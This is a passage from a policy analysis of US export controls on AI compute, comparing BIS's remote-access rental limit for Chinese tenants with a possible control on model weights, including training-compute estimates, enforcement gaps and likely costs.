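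Dividing 12,000,000 by 16 gives 750,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, whichever chips the data centre uses. At 40 per cent of that peak, a tenant could perform 3 × 10^17 operations per second, or about 10^25 in a year, which is a tenth of the old weight threshold of 10^26.

| Training run | Estimated operations | Time at the rental limit |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 2.5 × 10^24 | 3 months |
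| Kimi K2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10^24 | 1 year |
| Kimi K3, if trained on as many tokens as V4-Pro | 2 × 10^25 | 2 years |
| A model at the old weight threshold | 10^26 | 10.6 years |

A tenant just under the rental limit would have needed more than ten years to reach the old weight threshold. If it did all its training with 8-bit numbers, it could perform twice as many operations with the same TPP, but reaching the threshold would still take more than five years. The old threshold would therefore not have backed up the new rule against anyone who complied with that rule.

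The new limit fits the known cases of offshore training much better than the old threshold did. If the 2,400 chips in the Malaysian case were similar to H100s, they total about 38 million TPP, three times the limit. ByteDance's rental in Norway is about seven times the limit, and its planned cluster in Malaysia is more than 100 times the limit. BIS has also become stricter about small amounts of hardware. Faegre Drinker (2025) notes that the diffusion rule's exception for small buyers allowed up to 26.9 million TPP per recipient each year, more than twice what a data centre can now provide to Chinese customers without a licence.

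The rental limit still restricts only speed, so a tenant can run 750 H100s for as long as it likes. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash suggests that about four months of training at this speed can now produce a base model roughly as good as V4-Pro. In principle, a weight control would complement the rental limit because its threshold would be based on total training compute, however long the run takes, but that threshold would need to be far below 10^26 operations.

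### Does the limit apply to each customer or to all of them together?

Suppose three unrelated Chinese companies each rent 500 H100s in the same building. Each has about 7.9 million TPP, which is under the limit, but together they have nearly 24 million.

BIS's explanation of the rule supports either reading. One passage describes computing power provided to "an entity" from a listed country, while others refer to "companies". Among the law firms, Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* uses the singular and Morrison Foerster uses the plural. This wording is weak evidence for either reading, because lawyers often read a singular noun as including the plural.

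Counting each customer separately fits BIS's aim of preventing the training of advanced models, since rivals won't pool their chips. But it would be easy to exploit, because one developer could rent through three firms that appear unrelated. Counting all Chinese customers together is simpler for the operator, which would not have to find out whether they have a common owner.

Until BIS settles the question, a cautious operator should count its Chinese customers together towards the threshold. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves these customers from the rest. It also suggests the threshold as a topic for public comments, which are open until 19 January 2027. Under either reading, a tenant that stays within the limit can perform far fewer than 10^26 operations.

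### What might the rule still miss?

A weight control would help with some gaps in the rental rule, but the threshold it would need varies widely. A useful threshold can't be far below the 2 × 10^25 operations that K3, a published model, probably took to train.

| Possible gap | Would a weight control help? | Threshold it would need |
|---|---|---|
| A tenant just under the limit | Hardly | About 2 × 10^24 for a three-month run |
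| Several unlinked sites | A little | About 10^25 for four sites over three months |
| A hidden Chinese owner | In law, yes | 7.5 × 10^24 for the Malaysian case; higher for large operators |
| A foreign developer that sells its model to China | Yes | A few times 10^25 |
| Rental under a BIS licence | Yes, but a licence condition could do the same | None, if BIS uses a condition |
| Chips exempt as a recommender system | Yes, if someone trains another model on them | A few times 10^25 |
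| Chinese-owned data centres in the United States | Yes | A few times 10^25 |
| Chips outside US jurisdiction | No | None would work |
| Models trained before the rule | Only if they are still abroad | About 10^25 |

BIS counts several data centres as one if they are linked, which Morrison Foerster describe as being networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Spreading one training run over four sites would probably link them. A developer could more safely do pre-training at one site and use the others for experiments, synthetic data and specialised teacher models. These jobs don't need a constant connection, and together they often take more computation than the final run. A weight control would count some of this work towards the model's total, but not the experiments. Even if the developer used all the computation from four sites just under the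 limit for one model, the total over three months would be less than 10^25 operations.

**Hidden ownership.** BIS wrote the rental rule to cover indirect access, so a Chinese developer cannot lawfully avoid it by renting through a Singaporean intermediary, but it is hard to prove who the real customer is. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) describes Megaspeed as a nominally Singaporean company with deep ties to China. It bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. At the price per chip of ByteDance's planned cluster, that would buy about 66,000 B200s, enough to perform 10^26 operations in under three weeks. A hidden operation of that size is one of the few cases where even the old threshold might have mattered.

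A weight control has one legal advantage in these cases. If any transfer to China needs a licence, BIS has to prove only that the file was covered and went to China, not who owns the company that sent it. BIS would have trouble finding out that a covered file had gone to China, and a company that lies about its owner is unlikely to apply for the licence. But the control would give BIS a second violation to investigate, and a director in Kuala Lumpur who signed the lease in good faith might refuse to help with the transfer.

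A control on weights would cover a Malaysian developer that trains a model for itself and sells the weights to a Chinese company a year later. The rental rule probably would not, because it covers computing power provided "to or for" a company from a listed country, and nobody provided computing power to or for the buyer. The rental rule should already cover a Malaysian contractor that trains a model on behalf of a Chinese client.

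**Licensed and exempt use.** BIS may license some large rentals, and a licence to use the chips does not by itself stop the tenant from moving the trained model to its own country. Recommender systems, which ByteDance depends on for TikTok, present a different risk because a cluster big enough for that work can also train a language model when demand is low. A weight control would cover that language model if it were large enough. BIS would have to exempt recommender systems from the weight control, or a company could need a licence to transfer a program that recommends videos.

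**Data centres in the United States.** Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. The rental rule covers chips that are exported, or that change hands or uses abroad, so it doesn't cover chips that stay in the United States. A weight control would work best legally here, since weights trained in these data centres are already under US jurisdiction, but BIS might prefer to restrict the computing power here too. The Remote Access Security Act could give it firmer authority to do so. In *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) expected that bill or something similar to move forward.

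A weight control would not help if a developer trains in Malaysia on chips designed and made without American technology, because neither the rental rule nor a product rule for weights applies. Nor would it help against smuggled Nvidia chips in China, since a model trained there never has to cross a border. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. If the rental rule pushes developers from rented chips to smuggled ones, there will be fewer transfers for a weight control to stop.

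**Earlier models.** The remote access rule does not restrict the transfer of model weights that already exist, and it may lead customers to move them to China sooner. A customer whose compute provider expects to be refused a licence has until February to move its models, and copying one takes a few hours. A weight control could interrupt these transfers only if BIS introduced it without notice. With a 120-day delay like the one in 2025, every model that anyone wanted in China could be there before the control took effect.

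### What would a renewed control cost?

The drawbacks of a weight control depend mainly on its threshold and on whose models it covers. A worldwide control at 2 × 10^24 operations would cover a model trained for three months just under the rental limit. It would also cover ordinary models from allied countries, such as South Korea's A.X K2, which probably took about 2.8 × 10^24 operations to train. If A.X K2's developer had kept the weights private, the company would have needed a US licence or an exception to run a copy in Tokyo.

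BIS could spare most allied developers by controlling only transfers to China and the other embargoed countries, and to companies headquartered there, because few allied developers want to send a closed model to China. But their chips would still bring them under American jurisdiction, and a later administration could widen the control by changing a line in a table.

Cloud companies would have to ask about the model as well as the customer. The November rule already requires them to check owners, so asking about headquarters again would add little work. It is more intrusive to ask how large a model the customer plans to train, what data it will use and where the weights will go. Cloud companies would have to ask honest Malaysian start-ups these questions too, because a front company looks like an honest start-up.

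The first weeks of the rental rule suggest that businesses do much more than a rule requires. Nanos and colleagues relay reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to halt AI server shipments to the four Southeast Asian countries, that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and that banks had put related loans on hold. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis was tracking $12.58 billion of delayed or cancelled AI cloud business. These are effects of restrictions on chips, and nobody knows how much a weight control would add. But banks that won't finance a data centre while its licence is uncertain may also be wary of one that could be blamed if a model's weights went missing.

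A weight control would hinder research mostly through its rules on foreign nationals, if BIS again exempted permanent staff but not visiting researchers. A threshold of 10^26 operations would have affected the few people who study the internals of the largest closed models. A threshold of 10^25 or less would affect more university partnerships, and a professor might need a licence before letting a foreign doctoral student examine a company's weights. BIS could avoid most of this by exempting disclosures inside the United States. The exemption would weaken the control only slightly, because the rental gap concerns files made abroad.

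China could also retaliate. Its Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures the day after BIS released the remote-access rule, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). China would presumably object to a weight control too, although its own draft list would restrict Chinese companies that deploy certain models overseas.

### Who wants a weight control, and who prefers something else?

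The strongest official support for a weight control came from the Biden administration's BIS, which created one. The sponsors of the ENFORCE Act wanted authority over AI systems, which could have supported a similar control. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein called weights the clearest candidate for export control, but he was describing how the law works, not proposing a control on offshore tenants. Members of the House Select Committee on the CCP have been more concerned with remote access to chips and models, which a weight control would not stop.

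The Trump administration's Commerce Department removed the 2025 control and replaced it with restrictions on computing power. BIS (2026) described the November rule as a way to stop companies from using remote computing to get around existing restrictions, and said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. Commerce does not seem to object to controlling models in principle, since it restricted Anthropic's models by letter in June.

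Other critics have objected to broader or related controls. The American Action Forum criticised the ENFORCE Act, while R Street and Graylin and Rosenwasser opposed the June order against Anthropic. Graylin and Rosenwasser's concern about losing trust abroad applies strongly to a worldwide weight control but only weakly to one limited to China. Patel and colleagues support some restrictions on China but warn that badly designed ones damage American interests. They were writing about chips and remote access, but a weight control that caught A.X K2 and missed a smuggled cluster would be a fair example of the bad design they warn about.

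The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has repeatedly used a third approach, attaching conditions to chip licences and making buyers pass them on to their customers. Under the diffusion rule, some chip buyers had to make a promise about rental. JD Supra reports that BIS wanted to see this promise before delivery for orders above 253,000,000 TPP, or about 16,000 H100s. In January 2026, BIS used conditions again for certain chip sales to China. These require screening of remote users, and the applicant must list any who are located or headquartered in China, Russia and six other places. Neither set of conditions required the buyer to control a tenant's weights, but BIS could add that requirement.

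Suppose a data centre in Johor applies for a licence to keep serving ByteDance. BIS could approve it on condition that the rental contract bars ByteDance from moving the weights of any large model to China without permission, and that ByteDance's parent company signs it. BIS could also require the operator to report each month how many chips ByteDance used. If ByteDance moved a model's weights to China without permission, BIS could revoke the licence and refuse to approve further chips.

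For a tenant that BIS knows about, this looks better than a general weight control. It needs no product rule or worldwide threshold, it does not affect the Korean developer or the doctoral student, and BIS learns about the tenant before training starts. But the operator still cannot see what is in an encrypted file, and a contract does not bind a company that buys the model later. The conditions also would not reach a tenant that hides its owner or a Chinese company with its own data centre in Virginia, because neither has to ask BIS for the licence they would be attached to.
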